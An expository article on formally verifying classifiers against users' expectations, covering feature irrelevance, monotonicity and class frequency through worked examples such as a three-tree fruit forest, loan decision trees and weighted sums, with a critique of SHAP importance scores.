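# Checking a classifier against its user's expectations: feature relevance, monotonicity and class frequency

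## Classifiers, users' expectations and the questions that test them

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to cases, such as "grant" or "refuse" to a loan application, or "banana" or "apple" to a fruit. Most classifiers are now made by machine learning, in which an algorithm fits the program to past cases with known labels. A bank that uses such a program usually cannot tell from reading it how it will treat the next applicant, but the bank may still have firm views on how it should. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) gives an example: if the classifier grants a loan to an applicant who does not have a high income, it should not refuse her once her income rises and everything else about her stays the same. Other users might expect that an applicant's sex plays no part in the decision, or that most successful applicants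 have a job. One can turn each of these expectations into a precise question about the classifier's behaviour on all possible inputs, and answer it with a proof, a counterexample or an exact count.

The usual measure of a classifier's quality is its accuracy, the probability that it labels a randomly drawn case correctly. Since nobody knows the true distribution of cases, developers estimate accuracy on a test set, a sample of labelled cases kept out of training. A high score on the test set does not show whether the classifier meets the expectation about income. Suppose an application consists of twenty yes/no entries, one of which records whether the income is high. There are then 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible applications, which form 524,288 pairs whose members differ only in income. The expectation applies to every pair, but a test set of 10,000 applications drawn uniformly at random from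 all the possible ones would contain both members of only about 48 pairs.

Accuracy is the wrong statistic even for those 48 pairs, because it averages over right and wrong labels, and a violation of the expectation adds perhaps one error to the total. A violation may even add no errors. If a loan officer once refused the richer of two otherwise identical applicants, and the test set records that refusal as the correct label, a classifier that repeats the refusal is counted as correct. Conversely, a classifier that refuses everybody always meets the expectation but is useless.

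*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) describes two neural networks that scored similarly on a test set but behaved quite differently beyond it. Both distinguish the digit 1 from the digit 2 in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They have the same architecture but were trained from different random seeds. Their test accuracies were 98.18 and 96.93 percent. The minimum number of pixels one has to flip to change the label, averaged over all 2^256 possible images, was 11.77 for the first network and 3.62 for the second. Nobody could have guessed this threefold difference from the test accuracies alone. However, nearly all of those images look like no digit at all, and one pair of small networks is not enough to show how common such gaps are.

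### Features, instances and classes

A *feature* is a property used to describe a case to the classifier, such as income or colour. An *instance* is one assignment of values to all the features, whether or not it occurs in any dataset, so all 1,048,576 applications above are instances, including those that nobody will ever submit. A *class* is the set of all instances to which the classifier gives a certain label. Because the classifier can mislabel instances, the class "apple" may contain things that are not apples, and a user who questions the class is looking for such discrepancies.

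If every feature has just two values, 0 and 1, an instance is a row of *n* zeros and ones, and there are 2^*n* possible instances. A classifier with a single class is then a *Boolean function* *f* from {0,1}^*n* to {0,1}, with *f*(*x*) = 1 if the instance *x* belongs to the class and *f*(*x*) = 0 if it does not. A classifier with several classes has one such function for each class, so an instance can belong to two classes or to none. Two programs that label every instance alike compute the same Boolean function, even if one is a neural network and the other a list of rules.

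Real applications also contain categories and numbers. *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations* (Audemard, Koriche and Marquis, 2020; XAI is short for explainable AI) encodes a category with *p* possible values as *p* Boolean features, one per value, and requires that exactly one of them equal 1. An employment status that can be "employed", "self-employed" or "unemployed" thus becomes three features. Thresholds turn numbers into Boolean features. If a decision tree, a model that reaches its label through a branching series of tests, compares income only with 30,000 and 50,000, it treats incomes of 35,000 and 45,000 alike. The two features "above 30,000" and "above 50,000" therefore preserve everything about income that affects its decision. Darwiche notes that for models built from such trees, the learning algorithm has already chosen the thresholds. A neural network that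 works on the raw income has no ready-made thresholds, and replacing the number with a few of them produces a coarser model than the original. Both encodings also allow rows of zeros and ones that no applicant could produce, such as an income above 50,000 that is not above 30,000, and a check may have to exclude them.

### A classifier with three features

The 2020 paper by Audemard and colleagues contains an example small enough to check by eye. It has three features, sweet taste (SW), green colour (GR) and round shape (RO), and three classes, grapefruit, banana and apple. The classifier is a random forest, which combines decision trees by vote. It has three trees, and an instance belongs to a class if at least two of them give it that label. The table shows the results for all eight instances, where 1 means the instance belongs to the class and 0 means it does not.

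| SW | GR | RO | Grapefruit | Banana | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Instances are written in the order (SW, GR, RO). The grapefruit class consists of (0,0,0) and (0,0,1), the fruits that are neither sweet nor green. The banana class contains every instance that is not round. The apple class consists of (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), the fruits that are round and either sweet or green, but not both.

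One instance, (0,0,0), is ambiguous. The first tree labels it a grapefruit, the third labels it a banana and the second gives it both labels, so each class gets two votes. One other instance, (1,1,1), which is a sweet, green, round fruit, gets no label, because the three trees give it three different labels and none reaches two votes. Such a fruit is not unusual, but a user who had tried the classifier on a few others would not have suspected that this one gets no label.

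### Explaining one decision, verifying all of them

An *explanation query* is a question about why an instance received its label. The 2020 paper treats three sorts. The answer to the first is the smallest set of present features that is enough to keep the label when all other features are absent. The answer to the second is a minimal set of feature values, present or absent, that guarantees the label whatever the remaining values are. For example, the fruit (0,0,1) is a grapefruit because it is neither sweet nor green, and its roundness makes no difference. The answer to the third is the nearest instance with the label that the user expected. For a user who expected (0,0,0) to be an apple, the nearest apples are (0,1,1) and (1,0,1), each two changes away.

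A *verification query* is a question about the classifier's behaviour on all instances, and a user can ask it before the classifier has judged any cases. To check its expectation about income, for example, the bank asks whether the classifier could ever refuse an applicant a loan because of a higher income. A refused applicant may instead want an explanation of her own refusal.

An example in Darwiche's paper shows why answers about single cases are a poor substitute for checking the whole classifier. A classifier decides on admissions from five features, one of which, whether the applicant comes from a rich hometown, is protected, meaning that decisions ought not to depend on it. The classifier admits Robin and would admit her from any hometown. It also admits Scott, but would reject him if his hometown were not rich. An auditor who examined only Robin's case, and asked only whether a different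 hometown would have changed the outcome, would find no bias. A fuller explanation of her admission could have revealed it. Five minimal sets of characteristics each guarantee her admission, and three of them include the hometown. Darwiche points out that such a mixture implies a biased decision on some other applicant. But the auditor would need to see more than one of the sets to infer this, and an explanation tool that returned only one could easily have returned one of the two without the hometown.

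The 2020 paper defines eleven verification queries. In plain words, a user can ask:

- how many instances belong to a class, and which ones they are (two queries);
- how many instances receive several labels or none, and which ones they are (two queries);
- how frequent a feature is in a class, as a share of the class's members;
- whether a feature is *mandatory* in a class, so that every member has it, or *forbidden*, so that no member has it;
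- whether a feature is *irrelevant* to a class, so that changing its value never changes membership;
- whether a feature is *monotone* for a class, so that increasing it never removes an instance from the class, or *anti-monotone*, so that decreasing it never does;
- how similar two classes are, by either of two measures (two queries);
- how far the members of a class stray from a prototype that the user has in mind.

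The sections below cover the questions from this list about relevance, monotonicity and frequency, with mandatory and forbidden features discussed alongside frequency. These questions match the expectations that people without technical training state most readily, namely that something should not count, that more of something should not hurt, and that members of a class mostly look a certain way.

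The other queries can also be revealing, and they are quick to work out for the fruit classifier. The first measure of similarity divides the number of instances that two classes share by the number that belong to at least one of them. Grapefruit and banana share (0,0,0) and have five instances between them, so they score 1/5. Grapefruit and apple share none and score 0. The second measure is the proportion of features that stay the same in the smallest change from one class to the other. It is 1 for grapefruit and banana and 2/3 for grapefruit and apple. By both measures, grapefruits are closer to bananas than to apples in this classifier, which Audemard and colleagues take as a possible sign of a fault. The query about prototypes can be checked against a user who pictures an apple as sweet, round and not green, which is the instance (1,0,1). The only other apple, (0,1,1), differs from it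 in two of the three features.

Several of these queries are pointless when there is only one class and the classifier outputs yes or no, because no instance can be ambiguous or left without an answer. The 2021 paper by Audemard and colleagues, which covers these classifiers, keeps six of the eleven queries. The six include mandatory and forbidden features, which are the two extreme cases of frequency, but not frequency itself.

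With eight instances, we can answer all of this by looking at the table. With twenty features the table has about a million rows, and with a hundred it has more than 10^30, so we need a method that does not go through the rows. A *solver* is a program that takes a logical or arithmetic formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. To test the expectation about income, we give the solver a formula that describes a violation. Any assignment of values it finds is a counterexample, here a pair of applications. If it proves that none exists, the expectation holds for every instance.

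Answering the eleven verification queries can take very long because, according to the 2020 paper, all of them are *NP-hard* without assumptions about the form of the logical circuit that represents the classifier. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the large family known as NP, which most computer scientists think is impossible. An algorithm counts as fast here if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. NP-hardness describes the worst case, so a solver may still deal quickly with many of the classifiers that people build.

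### Origins in the analysis of Bayesian networks

The approach grew out of work on Bayesian networks, which are graphical models of probability distributions. To use one as a classifier, one computes the probability of, say, a disease given a patient's test results and answers "yes" if it passes a threshold. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, asked how much the probabilities in such a network can change without changing any of its decisions. They converted naive Bayes classifiers, the simplest type, into decision diagrams that classify every instance the same way. A decision diagram is a graph in which one follows a branch for the value of each feature until one reaches a "yes" or a "no".

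In *Monotonicity in Bayesian Networks*, van der Gaag and colleagues (2004) studied the expectation that more severe symptoms should lead to a more severe diagnosis. They proved that deciding whether a network meets this expectation is very hard in general, but their algorithm found a violation in a real oncology network. This was an early sign that such checks can find faults in models that specialists had built carefully.

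Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) point out in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* that a classifier that maps discrete features to yes or no defines a symbolic function, however it is implemented. The later work rests on this general point. Their example is a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions with four features: work experience, first application, entrance exam and grades. It computes a probability for each of the sixteen possible applicants and admits those who reach 0.50. An applicant with everything except good grades gets 0.5642 and one with everything gets 0.9971, but the resulting function maps both to 1. Because it doesn't keep the probabilities, the function is a table of the same kind as the one for fruit.

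That paper used the function for explanations. In a companion paper of the same year, *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), Shih, Choi and Darwiche used it to verify behaviour, with case studies in medical diagnosis and educational assessment. The 2020 paper by Audemard and colleagues credits them with earlier results on irrelevant and monotone features. Its own contribution was to make the queries independent of Bayesian networks. It assumes only that some logical circuit reproduces the classifier's labels, allows several classes at once, and works out which form of circuit allows a fast answer to each query. The 2021 paper compared types of model, from single decision trees to neural networks, by which queries can be answered quickly for each.

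More recent work has moved towards general query languages, in which users write their own questions instead of choosing from a list. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *ExplAIner*, also treat a model as a Boolean function, and prove that any fixed question in their language can be settled with a fixed number of solver calls, however large the model is. Most of the questions they work out are explanation queries. The result requires a quick way to check, given values for only some of the features, whether every way of filling in the rest leads to the same label. Decision trees meet this condition, as do certain restricted kinds of logical circuit.

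## Testing whether a feature is irrelevant to a class

A feature is irrelevant to a class if changing its value never changes whether an instance belongs to the class. A single pair of instances that differ only in that feature, one in the class and one outside it, therefore shows that the feature is relevant.

We can test whether a feature *x* is irrelevant to a class by conditioning, which means fixing a feature to a value and simplifying. Fixing *x* to 0 in the class's Boolean function *f* leaves a function of the other *n* − 1 features, and fixing *x* to 1 leaves another. For each assignment of values to the other features, these two functions give the results for the two instances that differ only in *x*. The feature is therefore irrelevant exactly when the two functions are equivalent. To check this with a solver, we give it two copies of the classifier that share every feature except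 *x*, set *x* to 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and require the outputs to differ.

In the fruit classifier, fixing green to either 0 or 1 leaves the same banana function, which is 1 for fruits that are not round and 0 for round ones, so green is irrelevant to the banana class. Fixing round to 0 leaves a function that is always 1, and fixing it to 1 leaves one that is always 0, so all four pairs are counterexamples and round is relevant. Audemard and colleagues suggest in their 2020 paper that a user would expect both results.

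It would be hard to see by reading the forest that colour is irrelevant to "banana", because a change of colour can change a single tree's vote even though it never changes the majority. The first tree, for example, labels a fruit a grapefruit if it is both sweet and green or neither, and considers the other labels only for the remaining fruits. When a circuit includes the votes of the single trees as auxiliary variables, Audemard and colleagues first eliminate these variables, since otherwise the two conditioned circuits could differ in the votes while agreeing on the class.

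When several Boolean features encode one category, such as employment status, flipping just one of them produces a row that no applicant could have. The test instead fixes the group to each of its *p* permitted settings and checks that the *p* resulting functions are equivalent, which takes *p* − 1 comparisons.

With only two classes, a feature that is irrelevant to one is irrelevant to the other, because the second class has the function 1 − *f*, which takes equal values on a pair exactly when *f* does. Audemard and colleagues (2021) require only that members of the class remain members when the feature flips. This is enough because if a non-member became a member, flipping the feature back would turn a member into a non-member.

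With several labels, a feature can be irrelevant to one class but relevant to another. Green is irrelevant to bananas, but changing the apple (0,1,1) from green to not green changes its label to grapefruit. A user who expects a feature to play no part in any decision must run the test once for each class.

### A feature with a weight but no effect

Many simple classifiers add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. A feature with a weight of zero is irrelevant, but a feature with a nonzero weight can be irrelevant too. For example, a classifier with three Boolean features might answer "yes" if 5*a* + 5*b* + *c* is at least 10. Here *c* has a weight of 1 but never affects the decision. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the total is 10 or 11, so the answer is "yes" whatever the value of *c*. Otherwise the total is at most 6 and the answer is "no".

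In general, a feature with positive weight *w* changes the answer only if the other features add up to at least *T* − *w* but less than the threshold *T*. With whole-number weights and *w* = 1, they must add up to exactly *T* − 1. In the example, they would have to add up to 9, but they can only add up to 0, 5 or 10.

This makes the question as hard as the *subset-sum problem*, which is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of whole numbers add up to exactly a target *t*. We can convert any such problem into a question about relevance by using the numbers as weights, adding one more feature with weight 1 and setting the threshold to *t* + 1. The added feature is relevant exactly when some of the numbers add up to *t*. Subset-sum is NP-hard, so testing irrelevance in weighted sums is NP-hard too. A neural network can consist of a single such sum, and networks with many of them are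 no easier to test. Testing irrelevance is also NP-hard for random forests and boosted trees, as proved in the 2021 paper.

Voting theorists call an irrelevant feature a *dummy player*, meaning a voter whose vote can never change the outcome. In the Council of the European Economic Community from 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each and Luxembourg one, and a qualified majority required twelve. Luxembourg could change the outcome only if the others cast exactly eleven votes in favour, which is impossible because all their weights are even.

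The best-known measure of a voter's power is the Shapley value, roughly the share of all orders of joining a coalition in which this voter turns it from losing to winning. A dummy is a voter whose Shapley value is zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) notes that computing these values for weighted voting is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP, but that *pseudo-polynomial* algorithms can do it fast when the weights are small. The same idea works for testing irrelevance. An algorithm can go through the other features one by one and keep a list of the totals they can reach, which takes at most about *n* times *T* steps. With 100 features and a threshold of 1,000, that is about 100,000 steps. The problem becomes difficult when the weights have many digits, as they often do in trained models.

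### Relevance to a class and to one prediction

Much of the literature on explanation uses "irrelevant" in another sense, based on *sufficient explanations*. A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee an instance's label, and it is *minimal* if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, call a feature relevant if it occurs in some minimal sufficient explanation of a given instance, necessary if it occurs in all of them and irrelevant if it occurs in none.

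A feature can be irrelevant to one prediction but still relevant to the class. One of their examples is a classifier with four features that outputs 1 if features 1 and 2 are both present, or 1 and 4, or 3 and 4. For the instance (0,1,0,0) it outputs 0, and the minimal explanations are that features 1 and 3 are absent, or that features 1 and 4 are absent. Feature 2 is in neither explanation, so it is irrelevant to this prediction. But it is relevant to the class, because adding it to (1,0,0,0) changes the output from 0 to 1.

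The two notions are nevertheless closely linked, because a feature is necessary for a prediction exactly when flipping it alone changes the label, as Huang and colleagues prove. If flipping a feature changes an instance's label, every sufficient explanation of the instance must contain that feature, since an explanation without it would still match the flipped instance and require the same label. Conversely, if flipping the feature doesn't change the label, the other features together form a sufficient explanation, and some minimal explanation lies within them.

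A feature that is relevant to a single prediction is also relevant to the class. If a minimal explanation contains the feature *x*, then *x* cannot be dropped, so some instance matches the rest of the explanation but has a different label. Giving *x* its original value in that instance makes the instance match the whole explanation, so it gets the original label. The two instances differ only in *x* and have different labels. So a feature is irrelevant to a yes/no classifier exactly when it is irrelevant to every prediction the classifier makes. The same argument supports Darwiche's point that the classifier must make a biased decision on some other applicant, because some of Robin's explanations include her hometown.

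For weighted sums, questions about one prediction can be much easier to answer than questions about the class. In *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs*, Izza and Marques-Silva (2022) rewrite a naive Bayes classifier with five yes/no features as a weighted sum that gives "yes" when it is positive. One instance scores 9.25, and would score −15.23 with every feature at its worst value. To explain the "yes", one sorts the features by how much each could lower the score, then fixes them, largest first, until the score must stay positive. The top three could lower it by 6.43, 6.43 and 5.90. Fixing all three raises the worst-case score by 18.76, which is enough to make it positive, but fixing only the first two is not. Most of the computation is sorting, so the method is fast even with thousands of features. It only has to consider the worst case, whereas a test of irrelevance must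 determine whether some total falls in a narrow interval below the threshold.

### Importance scores and the dispute over them

In practice, people who want to know whether a feature matters usually compute an importance score. The most popular tool, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, with features in place of voters. For a given instance, one fixes its features to their actual values one at a time and watches how the model's average output moves. A feature's score is the average movement at its turn, over all possible orders. As a formula, the score of feature *i* among *n* features is the sum, over all sets *S* of other features, of

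|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)),

where *v*(*S*), the *value function*, is the average output when the features in *S* are fixed. The usual argument for these scores, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats, is that no other method of attribution satisfies a certain list of four properties, one of which is that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output.

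Huang and Marques-Silva showed in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Marques-Silva and Huang give a small example in *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023). Their decision tree has four features and outputs 1 if feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present. The instance (0,0,0,0) gets 0, and its only minimal explanation is the absence of features 2, 3 and 4, so feature 1 is irrelevant to the prediction. Yet feature 1 has the largest score in absolute terms, at 0.1719 compared with −0.1198 for each of the others.

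They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four Boolean features. In 61.72 percent of them, at least one instance had an irrelevant feature with a larger absolute score than a relevant one. In 1.90 percent, an irrelevant feature had the largest absolute score for at least one instance. The first fault affects about 10 percent of individual predictions, and the second about 0.16 percent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings occur with any number of variables. But neither result shows how often they occur in trained models, which are not a uniform sample of all possible functions.

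These results all concern irrelevance to a single prediction. In the example, feature 1 is relevant to the class, since (0,0,0,1) gets 1 and (1,0,0,1) gets 0. Its high score can also be interpreted sensibly, because learning only that feature 1 is absent doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8. This fault cannot occur for a feature that is irrelevant to the class if all instances count equally in the averages, as they do in these examples. Fixing such a feature never changes any average, so its exact score is always zero.

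The opposite error, in which a relevant feature scores zero, is the dangerous one for an auditor. Létoffé and colleagues give a model with two Boolean features and a numerical output. The output is 1 if feature 1 is present; otherwise it is 3/2 if feature 2 is present and −1/2 if it is not. For the instance (1,1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output. If we fix feature 1 first, the average output rises from 3/4 to 1, and if we fix it second, the average falls from 5/4 to 1. The two changes cancel, so feature 1 scores 0, while feature 2 scores 1/4. Relevant features scored zero in 11.90 percent of the four-feature functions, so even an exact score of zero does not prove that a feature is irrelevant.

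*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates two objections: that there are other definitions of Shapley values for models, and that its example classifiers are small. It answers them mainly by pointing to the large number of counterexamples. The first objection is stronger than this answer suggests. *Null importance* (2026) finds that what it means for a feature to have no importance depends entirely on the choice of value function. Suppose a model outputs feature 1, and feature 2 always equals feature 1 in the data. If the value function averages the model's output over the cases in the data that match the fixed values, both features get the same score, although feature 2 is irrelevant to the class. If it averages the output after setting the fixed features by intervention and leaving the others as they were, feature 2 gets zero.

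Other defenders of SHAP point to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote one defence that cites discoveries published in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the paper that introduced SHAP. They reply that popularity is no substitute for rigour and call for reassessing the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP. Although citations cannot refute a counterexample, a counterexample with four features does not show that any of those conclusions was wrong.

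*The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the faults solely to the value function, so the critics have proposed other value functions, beginning with *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). In the version that Létoffé and colleagues present, *v*(*S*) is 1 if the features in *S* form a sufficient explanation and 0 if they do not. With this function, a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant to the prediction. In the four-feature example, feature 1 scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each.

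No polynomial-time algorithm for computing the corrected scores is known. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), which deals mainly with database queries, reports that even counting the minimal explanations of each size is intractable for almost any interesting type of classifier. The tool nuSHAP therefore approximates the scores by sampling. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on eleven datasets, using a measure of overlap between the top five features that runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was close to 0 for images of digits and 0.2 or less on several other datasets, but 0.84 on one small dataset and about 0.7 on another, so their report of "essentially no correlation" overstates the result. For complex models, nuSHAP checks whether an explanation is sufficient only on a sample of instances, so a score of zero does not prove that the feature is irrelevant for instances outside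 the sample.

Even an exact corrected score covers only one prediction. A user who expects a feature to play no part in the class would need a score of zero for every instance to confirm this, and the equivalence test checks the expectation directly.

### Protected features and their stand-ins

The most obvious use of the test, which Audemard and colleagues also propose, is to look for bias. For a protected feature such as sex, a counterexample is a pair of applicants who differ only in sex but get different answers. Such a pair is concrete evidence, and a person without technical training can understand it.

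A proof that a protected feature is irrelevant cannot rule out that another feature stands in for it. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply for a loan, and 800 of the women but only 100 of the men work part-time. A classifier that grants loans only to applicants in full-time work accepts 20 percent of the women and 90 percent of the men. Sex is irrelevant to its decisions, and a solver would quickly prove this. Deleting sex from the inputs would guarantee that it is irrelevant to any classifier, but would not change the gap in acceptance rates.

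The test misses the gap because it checks each possible kind of applicant once, regardless of how many applicants are of that kind, and the link between sex and part-time work depends on those numbers. A classifier can fail the test and have a smaller gap than one that passes. If this classifier also accepted women in part-time work, it would accept all the women and 90 percent of the men, but sex would be relevant to its decisions.

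An auditor who suspects that part-time work is standing in for sex can test that feature too. The test will show that part-time work matters, which the bank may readily admit and defend. To judge whether it matters as a substitute for sex, the auditor needs to know about the applicants and the bank's reasons. This is harder if several features, each only loosely linked to sex, together reveal an applicant's sex. Showing that the protected feature is irrelevant rules out direct dependence on it, but a claim of equal outcomes also needs data on real applicants.

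### Expecting a feature to matter

Users can also expect a feature to matter, such as shape in recognising a banana or existing debts in granting a loan. One pair of instances with different labels then confirms that the feature matters somewhere, and only a proof of irrelevance refutes the expectation. Such a proof can reveal a fault that someone inspecting the model would miss, since the feature may be among the inputs and even have a weight, like *c* in the sum above, without affecting the label.

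However, a single pair is weak confirmation because it doesn't show how often the feature changes the label. Consider two classifiers with twenty Boolean features. The first accepts an application only if all twenty are present, and the second accepts it if the number of features present is odd. A given feature changes the label in one of 524,288 pairs for the first classifier and in all of them for the second, but the test returns "relevant" for both. Tools for *sensitivity verification* search tree ensembles for pairs in which a feature changes the label, and they also need only one to report that a model is sensitive to that feature.

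One can measure how much a feature matters by taking all pairs of cases that differ only in that feature and finding the share in which the label changes. Voting theorists use the same share, named after Banzhaf, to measure a voter's power. In an example from the 2021 paper by Audemard and colleagues, a classifier recognises common hollyhocks by four features, none of which is irrelevant. A plant belongs to the class if it has deciduous foliage and either heart-shaped leaves or both large flowers and a light green stem. Changing the foliage alters the result in five of the eight pairs, changing the leaves in three, and changing the flowers or the stem in only one each. These shares give all plants equal weight, however common they are, so a feature that matters in one pair out of eight could decide most of the cases that a botanist sees, or none of them.

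## Testing whether a feature pushes the prediction in one direction

The bank's expectation about income is weaker than irrelevance. Income may affect the decision, but it should be monotone for the class "grant", so that raising an applicant's income, with everything else unchanged, never changes the decision from granting the loan to refusing it.

The test again compares the two functions that conditioning produces, one with the Boolean feature *x* fixed to 0 and one with it fixed to 1. The feature is monotone exactly when changing *x* from 0 to 1 never removes an instance from the class. This means that the function for 0 *entails* the function for 1, so wherever the first equals 1, the second does too. For an anti-monotone feature, changing *x* from 1 to 0 never removes an instance from the class, so the function for 1 entails the function for 0. A solver can search for a violation of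 monotonicity with two copies of the classifier, as for irrelevance, but now the copy with *x* = 0 must output 1 and the copy with *x* = 1 must output 0.

Two functions are equivalent exactly when each entails the other, so a feature is irrelevant exactly when it is both monotone and anti-monotone. A classifier that ignores income therefore passes the bank's test. If the bank also expects a higher income to help somebody, it needs to find a counterexample to anti-monotonicity, which is a pair of applicants in which the richer one gets the loan and the poorer one does not.

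In a yes/no classifier, a feature that is monotone for one class is anti-monotone for the other. Suppose income is monotone for "grant", so raising an applicant's income never loses her the loan. Then lowering income never moves an applicant out of "refuse", because raising her income back to its original level would take the loan away. With more than two classes, a feature that is monotone for one class need not be anti-monotone for another, because an instance that leaves one class can enter any of the others or none.

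### Two checks on the fruit classifier

Audemard and colleagues (2020) suggest that a fruit recognised as an apple should remain an apple if it turns green. The random forest from the first section violates this expectation. It classifies the fruit (1,0,1), which is sweet, round and not green, as an apple, but gives its green counterpart (1,1,1) no label. Sweet green apples exist, so the fault lies with the classifier. Green is not anti-monotone for apples either, since the forest classifies (0,1,1) as an apple but its non-green counterpart as a grapefruit.

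They also expect a sweet fruit recognised as a grapefruit to remain one if it turns sour, so sweetness should be anti-monotone for grapefruits. The table of the eight fruits confirms this. However, the paper describes the forest as "monotonic" for grapefruits with respect to sweetness. This is wrong by the paper's own definition, because making the grapefruit (0,0,0) sweet gives (1,0,0), which the forest recognises only as a banana. The word should probably be "anti-monotonic". The expectation holds only because the forest recognises no sweet fruit as a grapefruit, which a user may find more surprising than the anti-monotonicity itself.

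The same comparison of pairs gives a result for every feature and class:

| Feature | Grapefruit | Banana | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | anti-monotone | irrelevant | neither |
| Green | anti-monotone | irrelevant | neither |
| Round | irrelevant | anti-monotone | monotone |

Neither sweetness nor greenness consistently pushes the prediction toward or away from apple, because the forest classifies a round fruit as an apple only if it has exactly one of the two. Each feature therefore counts toward apple when the fruit lacks the other and against apple when the fruit has it.

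### Numerical features and ordered labels

For a numerical feature, the condition requires that if two instances differ only in that feature and the one with the lower value belongs to the class, the one with the higher value does too. There may be infinitely many such pairs, but a classifier that only compares the feature with *k* thresholds distinguishes *k* + 1 intervals, so it is enough to check that the function for each interval entails the function for the next one up. Income thresholds of 30,000 and 50,000, for example, give three intervals and require two checks.

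Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, give an example with ordered labels. A bank grants no loan, a low one, a medium one or a high one, and has records of five customers. In these records, a higher income never goes with a smaller loan, and neither does a longer contract. A decision tree that labels all five customers correctly works as follows:

- If the contract is shorter than 10, it grants a high loan for an income of at least 30 (thousand dollars) and no loan otherwise.
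- If the contract is 10 or longer, it grants a high loan for an income of at least 50 and a medium loan otherwise.

An applicant with an income of 30 gets a high loan with a contract of 9, but only a medium loan with a contract of 10. The solver Z3 found this pair using a formula that describes the tree. None of the five customers in the training data has both a short contract and an income of 30 or more, so the data do not show what loan such applicants should get. A model that reproduces its training data perfectly can therefore still violate an expectation that the data satisfy.

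When labels are ordered, as with loan sizes, the classes to test are "at least low", "at least medium" and "high". If a feature is monotone for all three, raising it never reduces the loan. The class "medium" is unsuitable because an applicant leaves it when their loan rises from medium to high, and nobody would object to that rise.

Sharma and Wehrheim also define a stricter property, under which an applicant whose income is at least as high as another's must get at least as large a loan, even if the two differ in every other respect. This is too strict for almost any purpose. Two applicants with the same income would each have to get at least as much as the other, so income alone would determine the loan. They note that the literature mostly uses "monotonicity" for the condition that holds the other features fixed.

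### Monotone scores and monotone labels

Many classifiers first compute a score, such as the estimated probability that the applicant will repay, and then compare it with a threshold. The score can dip without affecting the label. Suppose four applicants differ only in income, and the bank grants a loan if the score is at least 0.50:

| Income | Score | Label at 0.50 | Label at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
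| 20,000 | 0.55 | grant | refuse |
| 40,000 | 0.64 | grant | grant |
| 60,000 | 0.58 | grant | refuse |
| 80,000 | 0.72 | grant | grant |

The applicant with 60,000 scores lower than the applicant with 40,000, but at a threshold of 0.50 everybody gets the loan, so their labels provide no counterexample to monotonicity. If the bank raises the threshold to 0.60, the applicant with 60,000 loses the loan while the poorer applicant with 40,000 still gets it.

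A feature is monotone for the score exactly when it is monotone for the label at every threshold. If the score never falls, it can never drop below a threshold it has reached. If it falls from 0.64 to 0.58, the label changes from approval to rejection at any threshold above 0.58 and up to 0.64. A proof about the label therefore holds only for the threshold the bank checked, and a bank that raises the threshold to tighten its lending has to repeat the check. If the score also determines the interest rate, the bank should test the score itself, since the dip would make a richer applicant pay more than a poorer one even though both get the loan.

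When the score is a weighted sum, the sign of a feature's weight gives its direction. Shih and colleagues' naive Bayes classifier for admissions is equivalent to such a sum, and each of its four features raises the probability of admission. For example, an applicant with work experience and good grades has a probability of 0.9057, and passing the entrance exam would raise it to 0.9732. All four features are therefore monotone for admission at any threshold.

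A feature with a negative weight is certainly anti-monotone for "yes", but it might never change a "yes" to a "no", because a feature with a nonzero weight can still be irrelevant. It is both monotone and anti-monotone only if it is irrelevant. An auditor who wants to know whether it ever changes a "yes" to a "no" must therefore solve the same hard problem as when testing for irrelevance.

### Raising several features at once

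An applicant who gets a better job may have a higher income, more savings and a permanent contract all at once. Shih and colleagues call a yes/no classifier monotone if a positive instance stays positive when any number of its features change from 0 to 1. This holds whenever each feature is monotone on its own, so it needs no separate test. If we make the changes one at a time, no step turns the instance negative, so it is still positive at the end.

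Audemard and colleagues' hollyhock classifier, for example, is monotone in all four features. A plant with deciduous foliage and heart-shaped leaves, (1,1,0,0), belongs to the class. It stays in the class after we add large flowers, giving (1,1,1,0), and after we also add a light green stem, giving (1,1,1,1).

Checking only pairs of applications that differ in exactly one feature saves a great deal of work. With twenty Boolean features, there are 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, pairs in which one application has every feature the other has, counting each application paired with itself. Only about 10.5 million pairs differ in exactly one feature, and twenty entailment checks cover them all.

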